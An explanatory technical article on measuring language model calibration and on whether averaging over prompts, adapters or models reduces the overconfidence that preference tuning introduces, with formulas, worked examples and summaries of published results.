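# Ensembling prompts, adapters and models to improve language model uncertainty estimates

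## Confidence, calibration and what preference tuning does to them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Pretraining on a very large body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Supervised training on example conversations turns the base model into an assistant. Preference tuning then adjusts the assistant using human or AI judgements of its answers, for example by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Tuned models follow instructions far better than base models and often answer a few more questions correctly, but they also tend to give their wrong answers a high probability, so a user cannot tell wrong answers from right ones by their probability.

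Ensembling is one way to repair this. It combines predictions from several prompts, adapters or models, in the hope that a mistake made by only one of them will count for less. Whether this works for language models depends on what their confidence consists of and how miscalibrated it is to begin with.

### Where the confidence comes from

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the preceding tokens. Researchers often raise the product for an answer of *T* tokens to the power 1/*T*, so that long answers do not get low confidence just because they are long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion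 in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that even for multiple-choice questions, the measured confidence depends on which tokens are counted as the answer.

Confidence can also be estimated from how often a model gives the same answer. If it is asked a question twenty times and fourteen answers name Canberra, its confidence in Canberra is 0.7. Free-form answers must first be grouped by meaning, since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer. Frequencies are informative only if the samples vary as much as they should, and tuning seems to impair this too. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares how well tuned models and their base models draw samples from a given distribution, using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. On average, the distance was larger for the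 tuned models by 0.15 for Llama 3.1, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen2.5. The base models were not reliable samplers either, and the task is not question answering, but a model that varies its output too little will also repeat a wrong answer too often.

Finally, a user can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and any task, though the number shifts with the wording of the request. In a hybrid method called P(True), the user shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the token "true". *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) covers all of these methods, along with others that look inside the network and so require its weights.

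Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all of these signals. Companies' interfaces offer fewer, and the number has been shrinking. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* states that requests must leave out token probabilities and the sampling temperature (which controls how varied the answers are) unless reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for requests in OpenAI's format ignores requests for token probabilities, returns one answer per request, and rejects temperatures below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. A developer reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, that Gemini 2.5 Flash returns token probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not. With many of the strongest closed models, users can therefore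 only call the model repeatedly or ask it to state a percentage.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. We can calculate the usual measures from the ten invented answers below.

| Answer | Confidence | Result | Squared error | Log loss |
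|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.93 | right | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.69 | right | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.67 | wrong | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 0.65 | wrong | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 0.63 | right | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.61 | wrong | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| **Mean** | **0.80** | **0.60 right** | **0.24** | **0.71** |

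The average confidence is 0.80 and the accuracy 0.60, so this model is overconfident by 0.20.

Expected calibration error (ECE) makes the same comparison within bins of similar confidence. With *N* answers in *M* bins,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in bin *B<sub>m</sub>*. With bins one tenth wide, answers 1 to 5 share a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.80, a gap of 0.15. Answers 6 to 10 average 0.65 and are right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.25. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.20. The result depends on where the bin edges lie, which papers seldom justify.

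The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Here it is 0.24. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. For a right answer that is the confidence itself, and for a wrong answer it is whatever the confidence left over: answer 3 left 0.05, and −ln 0.05 is 3.00. That one answer supplies 42% of the total log loss. Both are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities. (Some papers compute the Brier score over all the options of a question instead of the chosen one, so values from different papers may not be comparable.)

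AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Here, higher uncertainty means lower confidence. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Several papers on language models call AUROC "calibration", but it measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Subtracting 0.20 from every confidence in the table lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0.05 but leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order does not change. An ensemble can therefore rank its answers better without becoming less overconfident, and the reverse also happens. ECE does not measure ranking, so a model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.60 would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Its log loss would be 0.67, slightly better than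 the overconfident model's 0.71, even though the overconfident model separates some right answers from wrong ones.

### Base models against tuned models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the observation widely known. On part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects, the base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. The base and RLHF models did equally well on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so a loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the change. OpenAI showed the result in two plots, without reporting an ECE, and did not say which step of post-training was responsible.

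The most careful recent measurement is by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Earlier comparisons had changed both the tuning and the prompt format, because tuned models normally run inside a chat template, the markers that divide a text into user and assistant turns, and base models do not. To separate the two effects, they ran each tuned model with the template and also without it, on the same plain prompt as its base model. They tested six pairs of open models on MMLU and measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters.

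| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
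| Gemma 3 (4) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| **Mean** | **68.1%** | **72.9%** | **0.062** | **0.193** | **0.220** |

Tuning causes most of the loss of calibration, adding 0.131 to the average ECE, while the template adds another 0.027. The paper reports these increases as 13.1% and 2.74%, meaning percentage points of ECE. In relative terms, the ECE more than triples. The effect varies widely across models, from a modest loss of calibration in the larger Llama to a severe one in the smaller Gemma.

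The paper describes ECE and Brier score as covering the probabilities of all four options, but the smaller Gemma's Brier score doesn't fit that description. Its score of 0.416 at 58% accuracy is higher than four probabilities that sum to one can produce, and it is almost exactly what a model that is nearly always certain would score on its top answer alone. The comparison between base and tuned models holds whether the scores cover all four options or only the top answer, but comparing these ECEs with another paper's is riskier.

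Asking the models directly for their confidence did not help. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and measured the model's confidence in it as P(True), as a percentage, and as a word on a seven-step scale. With the chat template, the tuned models' average ECE on the three methods was 0.29, 0.61 and 0.50, compared with 0.10, 0.39 and 0.34 for the base models. Three of every four answers judged this way are wrong, so a model that tends to endorse any answer it is shown scores very badly, probably worse than it would on the answers it actually picks. Other work has found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in some tuned models, and the difference in set-up may partly explain the conflicting results.

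The same experiment showed what the paper calls an ownership bias. When the identical answer was in the user's turn instead of the assistant's, the tuned models' ECE fell to 0.19, 0.43 and 0.24. Confidence over four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, it added up to 198–315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and 135–243% when they were in the user's. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, showed the same bias, with an ECE 0.08 to 0.11 higher for answers in the assistant's turn. Moving the answer into the user's turn needs no training or extra computation, so it is a sensible baseline for evaluating ensembles.

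The calibration gap between base and tuned models looks larger on harder questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.02 to 0.07 for seven base models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families and 0.33 to 0.66 for their tuned versions. Accuracy rose in some models after tuning and fell in others. The tuned version of the smallest Gemma answered 14% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.66. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 80%.

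It is less clear how much of this comes from preference tuning and how much from the supervised training before it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared Mistral-7B, a version with supervised training only, and a version with DPO added after that, measuring confidence over answers grouped by meaning. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. They attribute this to the training loss, since pretraining and supervised training both minimise log loss, a proper score, and DPO does not. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that instruction tuning makes open models overconfident on MMLU whichever tuning dataset their developers used, and concludes that supervised training contributes too. The Mistral comparison isolates the preference step more cleanly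 but covers only one lineage. Within RLHF, one suspected cause is reward models that favour confident answers whether or not they are right.

Little calibration data has been published for the newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results. Outsiders cannot easily measure calibration themselves, because several of the newest interfaces do not provide token probabilities.

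### From deep ensembles to ensembles of prompts

The idea of using an ensemble to get better probabilities from neural networks, and not just better accuracy, goes back to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Their recipe is short. Train several copies of a network on a proper score, five by default, each from its own random starting weights and with the data in its own random order. Then average the probabilities:

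$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x),$$

where *x* is the input, *y* a possible answer, *M* now the number of members and θ<sub>m</sub> the weights of member *m*. They gave every network the whole dataset. The older practice of drawing a random sample with replacement for each member leaves it with only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in their experiments it made the results worse. Random starts and shuffling supplied enough variety.

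On ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, a single network had a log loss of 0.959. Two networks reduced it to 0.867, five to 0.809 and ten to 0.789, and the error rate fell from 22.2% to 18.7%. More than half of the improvement in log loss came from adding the second network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested networks on classes absent from their training data, such as letters for networks trained only on digits. As the ensemble grew, its pooled prediction spread probability more evenly across the known classes, which is the right response to an image that fits none of them.

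Developers are unlikely to pretrain a frontier language model five times just to improve its probabilities, so ensembles of language models vary something that takes less compute. Rewording the prompt takes the least, since one model can answer the same question in several wordings. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its RLHF-tuned chat version and found the chat version consistently more sensitive to paraphrase. Paraphrasing did little for the calibration of the base model, which was already good on each wording separately. This is a reason to expect paraphrasing to help tuned models more. A second kind of ensemble keeps the question fixed and changes the few-shot examples, the solved problems that precede it in the prompt.

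A LoRA adapter is a small pair of low-rank matrices trained on top of frozen model weights. An ensemble can include several, each trained from a different random start or on a different share of the data. Whole models from different developers come closest to a deep ensemble, and only they can have no weights in common. Members that differ only in their prompts share every weight, and those that differ only in their adapters share nearly all. This matters because averaging can remove only the errors on which the members differ.

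## What averaging can correct and what it cannot

For squared error, a few lines of algebra show how much an average gains on its members. Take one question and one possible answer to it. Let *p<sub>m</sub>* be the probability that member *m* assigns to the answer, *p̄* the average of these probabilities over all *M* members, and *y* the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each member's error is the error of the average plus the member's own deviation from the average:

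$$p_m - y = (\bar p - y) + (p_m - \bar p).$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term contains the sum of the deviations from the average, which is always zero, so it drops out and leaves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-y)^2 = (\bar p-y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

The members' mean Brier score equals the Brier score of their average probability plus the variance among their probabilities. Averaging therefore improves on the members' mean score by exactly that variance, which is never negative. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity for neural networks that predict a number. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that it also holds for unequal weights that sum to one. The identity requires all the probabilities to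 refer to the same answer. If one model is 90% sure of Canberra and another is 90% sure of Sydney, their probabilities for Canberra are 0.90 and at most 0.10.

Suppose the answer is wrong, and compare two ensembles of three members each.

| Probabilities given to the wrong answer | Average | Members' mean squared error | Squared error of the average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.90, 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.691 | 0.656 | 0.035 |
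| 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9605 | 0.9604 | 0.0001 |

Averaging removes about 5% of the members' average error in the first ensemble. The third member alone scores 0.303, far better than the pool, which is possible because the identity guarantees an improvement only over the average member. Averaging removes almost none of the error in the second ensemble because all three members make the same mistake with the same confidence. Adding a hundred more like them would leave the average at 0.98.

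The variance depends only on the predictions, so anyone can compute it without knowing the right answer. It is also a lower bound on the members' mean squared error, so if the members disagree widely, at least some of them must be badly wrong. Members that agree closely may still all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby made the same point about networks trained on the same examples, and proposed labelling the inputs on which the networks disagree most.

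### The gain in log loss

The corresponding gain in log loss is the spread, the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction. Its formula depends on the pooling rule. A linear pool averages the probabilities, so its loss is the negative log of the arithmetic mean of the probabilities given to the truth. The members' average loss is the negative log of the geometric mean of the same numbers. The spread is therefore

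$$\rho_{\text{linear}} = \ln\frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(y^*)}{\prod_m p_m(y^*)^{1/M}},$$

where *y\** is the true answer. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, so the spread is never negative.

A geometric pool averages the log probabilities and then divides by a constant *Z* so that the results sum to one. Before the division, its loss on the truth is exactly the members' average loss. The division lowers the loss by −ln *Z*, whichever answer is true:

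$$\rho_{\text{geometric}} = -\ln Z, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\prod_m p_m(y)^{1/M} \le 1.$$

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove both results in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. They show that for squared error, log loss and a wider family of losses, each loss has one pooling rule whose gain depends only on the predictions. This rule is the plain average for squared error and the geometric pool for log loss.

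If the question in the example has two options, the members of the first ensemble gave the true answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.45. Their log losses are 3.91, 2.30 and 0.80, which average 2.34. The linear pool gives the true answer a probability of 0.19, so its loss is 1.66, which is 0.68 below the average. If the favoured answer had been right, the linear pool's loss would have been only 0.03 below the average. The geometric pool's loss is 0.13 below the average in both cases. The second ensemble's average loss is 4.01, which the linear pool reduces by 0.10 and the geometric pool by 0.002.

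More members help less and less, because the loss approaches a floor. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, treated the members as independent draws from a distribution, and wrote μ for the mean probability the truth receives and σ² for its variance. The expected log loss of a linear pool of *M* members is then approximately

$$-\ln\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2 M}.$$

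The second term shrinks as members join, but the first does not depend on *M*. If members give the correct answer an average probability of 0.02, the average loss cannot fall below 3.91, however large the ensemble. In their experiments with image classifiers, even very large ensembles needed temperature scaling, sometimes to make them less confident and sometimes more.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies this split to next-token prediction. It divides a model's avoidable loss into a visible part, equal to the spread, and an invisible part, which remains after pooling. The invisible part includes the members' shared error, so its size can't be judged from how much they disagree.

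Whether an ensemble can reduce shared error depends on where its members come from. Wood and colleagues show that if the members are random draws from one family, such as networks that differ only in their random starts, the pool has the same bias as its members and only the variance falls. If they come from different families, the pool's bias is lower than its members' average bias. Both results assume that the pooling rule matches the loss. By the same reasoning, pooling many prompts for one model brings the prediction closer to that model's average over all such prompts, but does not remove any overconfidence that preference tuning put into that average.

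### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

Most ensembles fall between the two in the example, since their members share some of their errors but not all. Suppose that over many questions each member's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. There are *M* variances, each σ², and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances, each *r*σ². Dividing by *M*² gives the variance of the average error:

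$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)r\sigma^2}{M^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}\bigl[1+(M-1)r\bigr].$$

Independent members would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The effective number of members, meaning the number of independent members that would give the same variance, is therefore

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)r}.$$

For any positive *r*, this number rises towards 1/*r* as *M* grows and never passes it.

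| Members | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.78 | 1.92 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 3.57 | 2.17 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 4.81 | 2.46 | 1.66 | 1.11 |
| Ceiling, 1/*r* | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.4, five members are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding 95 more raises that number by only about 0.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985) described this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They studied estimates with jointly normal errors and called the upper bounds on their combined precision "remarkably low".

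Language models can come close to these ceilings. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten language-model judges choose the better of two responses. The judges' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Asking one model again adds even less. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings by the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones. For the model with the highest correlation between its repeated ratings, ten more ratings raised the figure only from 1.116 to 1.123.

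The formula is exact only when all members have the same error variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes, and when all pairs are equally correlated. Unequal correlations may matter little in practice. For nine judges from seven model families, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an effective number of 2.18 from the formula and 2.16 from a method that does not require equal correlations. The ceiling also assumes equal correlations, and Hossain and colleagues warn against treating it as a bound for every set of members. Adding a member whose errors are unlike the others' can lower the average correlation and raise the ceiling.

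A more serious limitation for calibration is that the effective number describes only the variance of the errors. If every member is overconfident by *b* on average, the mean squared error of the pool is *b*² + σ²/*M*<sub>eff</sub>, and adding members does not reduce *b*². The ten invented answers in the previous section had an average error of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.24, so *b*² is 0.04 and σ² is 0.20. Suppose five members choose the same ten answers, each with that average error and variance. Their errors must be highly correlated, because an answer that is wrong for one is wrong for all. With *r* = 0.9, pooling lowers the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.22 and leaves the average overconfidence at 0.20.

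### Why the linear pool can only lower confidence

Pooling does lower average confidence when the members choose different answers. Let *a* be the answer to which the linear pool gives its highest probability. No member gives *a* more than it gives its own favourite, so

$$\bar p(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(a) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_y p_m(y).$$

The left side is the pool's confidence and the right side is the members' mean confidence. Suppose three members give options A, B and C the probabilities (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) and (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). Their confidences are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.77. The pool chooses A with a confidence of only 0.67, because the second member gives A a probability of 0.30. The two sides are equal only if *a* is a favourite of every member. In the wrong-answer example, all three members of the first ensemble favoured the same answer,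 so the pool's confidence of 0.81 was their mean confidence. The argument does not apply to the geometric pool, whose confidence for that ensemble is 0.89.

The inequality holds whether or not the members are overconfident. Wu and Gales (2021) conclude from this, in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, that a linear pool of calibrated members can stay calibrated only if it is no more accurate than its members are on average. Suppose the members' average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%. If the pool is right 84% of the time, its average confidence is still at most 80%, so it is underconfident by at least four points. Wu and Gales calibrated image classifiers of three architectures, then pooled those of each architecture, and every pool was underconfident.

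Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, worked out the size of the effect for questions with two possible answers. Their calibration score is the Brier score minus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is the expected Brier score of a calibrated model. It is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Pooling lowers the Brier score by the variance among the members' predictions and raises *p*(1 − *p*) by the same amount, so the calibration score falls by twice the variance. It falls even when all members favour the same answer and pooling leaves their average confidence unchanged, because it gives more weight to gaps between confidence and accuracy at extreme probabilities.

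Pooling makes calibration worse if the members are already underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained image classifiers with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to leave networks underconfident. One of their ensembles consisted of copies of a single network with random units switched off. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class image benchmark, its members had an average ECE of 0.049, and the pool had an ECE of 0.09. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports the same underconfidence in ensembles that forecast El Niño, mostly at short range, and notes that it can affect any method that averages probabilities to gain accuracy. That includes averaging over prompts.

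For tuned language models, which start out heavily overconfident, pooling is more likely to lower confidence too little than too much. Suppose five prompts each give one model an average confidence of 0.95 on two-option questions, and the model is right 70% of the time. On 80% of the questions, all five prompts lead to the same answer, so the pooled confidence stays at 0.95. On the rest, three prompts favour one option and two the other, each with a probability of 0.95, so the pooled confidence in the majority option is 0.59. The average confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.88. If accuracy does not change, overconfidence falls only from 0.25 to 0.18.

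An ensemble therefore corrects overconfidence only to the extent that the overconfidence varies between members. This can be tested on labelled questions by comparing confidence with accuracy separately for questions on which all members pick the same answer and questions on which they disagree. Where they agree, a linear pool has the same accuracy and average confidence as its members, so any overconfidence is shared and pooling does not reduce it. Where they disagree, the pool is less confident than its members are on average, and the comparison shows whether its confidence has fallen too little or too far.

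## Averaging over rephrased prompts and few-shot examples

In a prompt ensemble, one model answers the same question in several forms and the user averages the answers. This requires no training and no second model. Averaging can correct only the errors that change with the form of the question. Studies disagree about how much of a tuned model's overconfidence changes in this way, partly because some measure ECE and others measure only AUROC.

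### Building the ensemble

The user starts by creating variants of the prompt that should all have the same answer. A language model, usually the one that will answer, can paraphrase the question. Other variants change the instruction around the question, list the answer options in a different order, or include different few-shot examples. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, hid the answer options from the model that wrote the paraphrases, so that the options could not influence the wording.

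The model then answers each variant. If the interface returns token probabilities, a single pass per variant gives a probability for every option. Otherwise the user collects one or more answers per variant.

Before averaging, the user has to match the outputs to a common set of answers. Free-form answers need grouping by meaning. Reordered options need relabelling, because the letter A stands for a different option in each variant. Suppose an invented model receives the question about Australia's capital with its four options in four orders, and the user has already converted the letter probabilities back to cities:

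| Order of options A to D | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Canberra, Melbourne, Perth, Sydney | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Melbourne, Perth, Sydney, Canberra | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Perth, Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| **Mean** | **0.42** | **0.48** | **0.07** | **0.03** |

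This model favours whichever option comes first. In the original order, it gives Sydney the highest probability, 0.60. Each city comes first once in the four orders, so averaging gives no city an advantage from coming first, and Canberra has the highest average probability, 0.48.

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, applied this method to two small Qwen3 models on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. Averaging over four orders of the answer options raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the one with 1.7 billion. When the options were shown in eight different orders, the smaller model changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions. The largest gain came when they compressed the smaller model's weights to 4 bits, which gave it a strong preference for one letter. Averaging then raised accuracy from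 35.1% to 47.8% and cut the ECE from 0.33 to 0.09. Position bias is unusually easy to correct, though, because the user knows in advance which set of orders will cancel it, while no set of paraphrases is guaranteed to cancel the effect of wording.

Some published methods skip the matching step. *Grounded or Guessing?*, a 2026 paper on models that answer questions about images, describes a prompt ensemble that averages the probabilities of whatever answer each paraphrase produces. If three paraphrases produce Canberra, Sydney and Canberra, each with a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.9. The pooled probability of Canberra is at most 0.63, because Canberra has a probability of at most 0.1 under the second paraphrase. The method therefore measures the members' mean confidence, which does not fall when they contradict each other.

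Instructions can also change which answers are possible. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) combines each of 30 paraphrases of a question with each of four instructions, one of which tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. Anyone averaging over these prompts has to decide whether to count the "I don't know" responses, which lowers the confidence in every other answer, or leave them out.

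When token probabilities are unavailable, the simplest confidence score is the share of prompt variants that produce the most common answer. Ten variants allow only ten levels of confidence, and a unanimous vote gives 100%. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) defines this score and two alternatives, the average probability of the chosen answer and one minus the entropy of the votes. The entropy-based score also reflects how the votes for other answers are distributed.

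### How much calibration error averaging removes

Early studies found that combining prompts improved calibration. *Strength in Numbers* (Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze, 2023) used agreement between prompts as the confidence of T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3 on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. This was better calibrated than the log probability of the answer to a single prompt. *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues) introduced CAPE, which paraphrases the prompt template or permutes the answer options and runs all the variants as one batch. The paper reports significant calibration gains for instruction-tuned models. *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues) also found better calibration from pooling automatically generated prompts that test whether a model knows a fact.

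Yang and colleagues tested a version that works with any interface. They rewrote each question ten times, took the model's most likely answer to each rewrite, and used the share of the ten that matched the most common answer as the confidence in that answer. They tried four styles of rewriting, and replacing words with synonyms and adding detail worked best on average. The table gives the results for synonyms on two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

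| Questions and model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ten rewordings | ECE, original | ECE, ten rewordings | Brier, original | Brier, ten rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, Mistral 7B | 74.2% | 61.9% | 0.258 | 0.120 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Hard, Llama 2 13B | 50.8% | 44.5% | 0.492 | 0.084 | 0.983 | 0.714 |
| Easy, Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 75.3% | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.269 | 0.297 |
| Easy, Llama 2 13B | 61.7% | 54.6% | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.767 | 0.580 |

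The large drop in ECE is measured against a weak baseline, which gives every answer a confidence of 100%, so its ECE equals its error rate. The comparison shows that votes are better than trusting every answer, but it doesn't test whether they are better than token probabilities. Accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points. The Brier score, here summed over all the options, reflects that loss. For Mistral, it hardly changed on the hard questions and got worse on the easy ones. Averaged over all settings, the Brier score was best with about five rewritings, while ECE and AUROC kept improving with more.

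They also explain why votes over rewordings should say anything about confidence. Suppose the model's logit for answer A exceeds that of the runner-up by *d* for an average wording, and each particular wording shifts the gap by a random amount. The model answers A whenever the shifted gap is positive. If the shifts follow a logistic distribution with mean zero and scale *s*, the share of wordings that lead to A is

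$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/s}}.$$

With *s* = 1, this share is the probability of A against the runner-up under the model's logits, so the votes recover a number that the interface does not show. A larger *s* has the same effect as temperature scaling with temperature *s*. If *d* is 3, the share is 0.95 for *s* = 1 and 0.82 for *s* = 2.

Under this model, if wording shifted the logits equally on every question, averaging over ten rewordings would have the same effect as applying one temperature but take more compute. The ranking of the answers would stay the same. There is also no reason to expect *s* to match the temperature that would correct the language model's overconfidence. Rewording adds information only if the answers that depend most on the wording are also more often wrong.

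Hua, Svegliato and colleagues directly compared averaging with temperature scaling in *Calibrating Black Box LLMs with Prompt Variations*. They used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, both to write variations of each question and to answer them. They averaged its probabilities for the answer options over the variations and tested the result on 100 questions from each of nine multiple-choice datasets.

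| Method | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.141 | 0.32 | 64% |
| Average over variations | 0.116 | 0.27 | 62% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.090 | 0.22 | 64% |
| Average, then temperature scaling | 0.039 | 0.21 | 62% |

Averaging alone removed 18% of the ECE, temperature scaling alone removed 36%, and the two together removed 72%. This fits the previous section's argument that averaging lowers confidence where the variations disagree, and temperature scaling can then reduce the overconfidence they share. But Hua and colleagues do not say how many variations they used or which questions they fitted the temperature on, and fitting it on the test questions would make both of the scaled results look better than they should. Also, when the ECE is computed for all 900 questions together, overconfidence on one set can offset underconfidence on another. The average of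 the nine separate ECEs fell by 58%, from 0.136 to 0.057. With temperature scaling already applied, averaging improved the Brier score by only 0.01.

Averaging alone cut the ECE by about 30% on questions about history and physics. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it cut the ECE by only 12%, from 0.235 to 0.206, and accuracy fell from 47% to 43%. Rephrased prompts are likely to produce the same misconception, because the model's error concerns the subject rather than one phrasing.

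### Learning which prompts to trust

An equal-weight average gives a poor prompt as much influence as a good one. Tonolini, Massiah and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, learn a weight for each prompt from a small labelled set. Their prompts are different instructions for the same classification task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. If *L<sub>i</sub>* is the total log probability that the model gives to the correct labels under prompt *i*, they choose weights *w<sub>i</sub>* that sum to one and maximise

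$$\sum_i w_i L_i - \sum_i w_i \ln w_i.$$

The first term rewards prompts under which the labels were likely. The second is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are all equal. Setting the derivatives to zero, with a multiplier to keep the sum at one, gives the solution

$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i}}{\sum_j e^{L_j}}.$$

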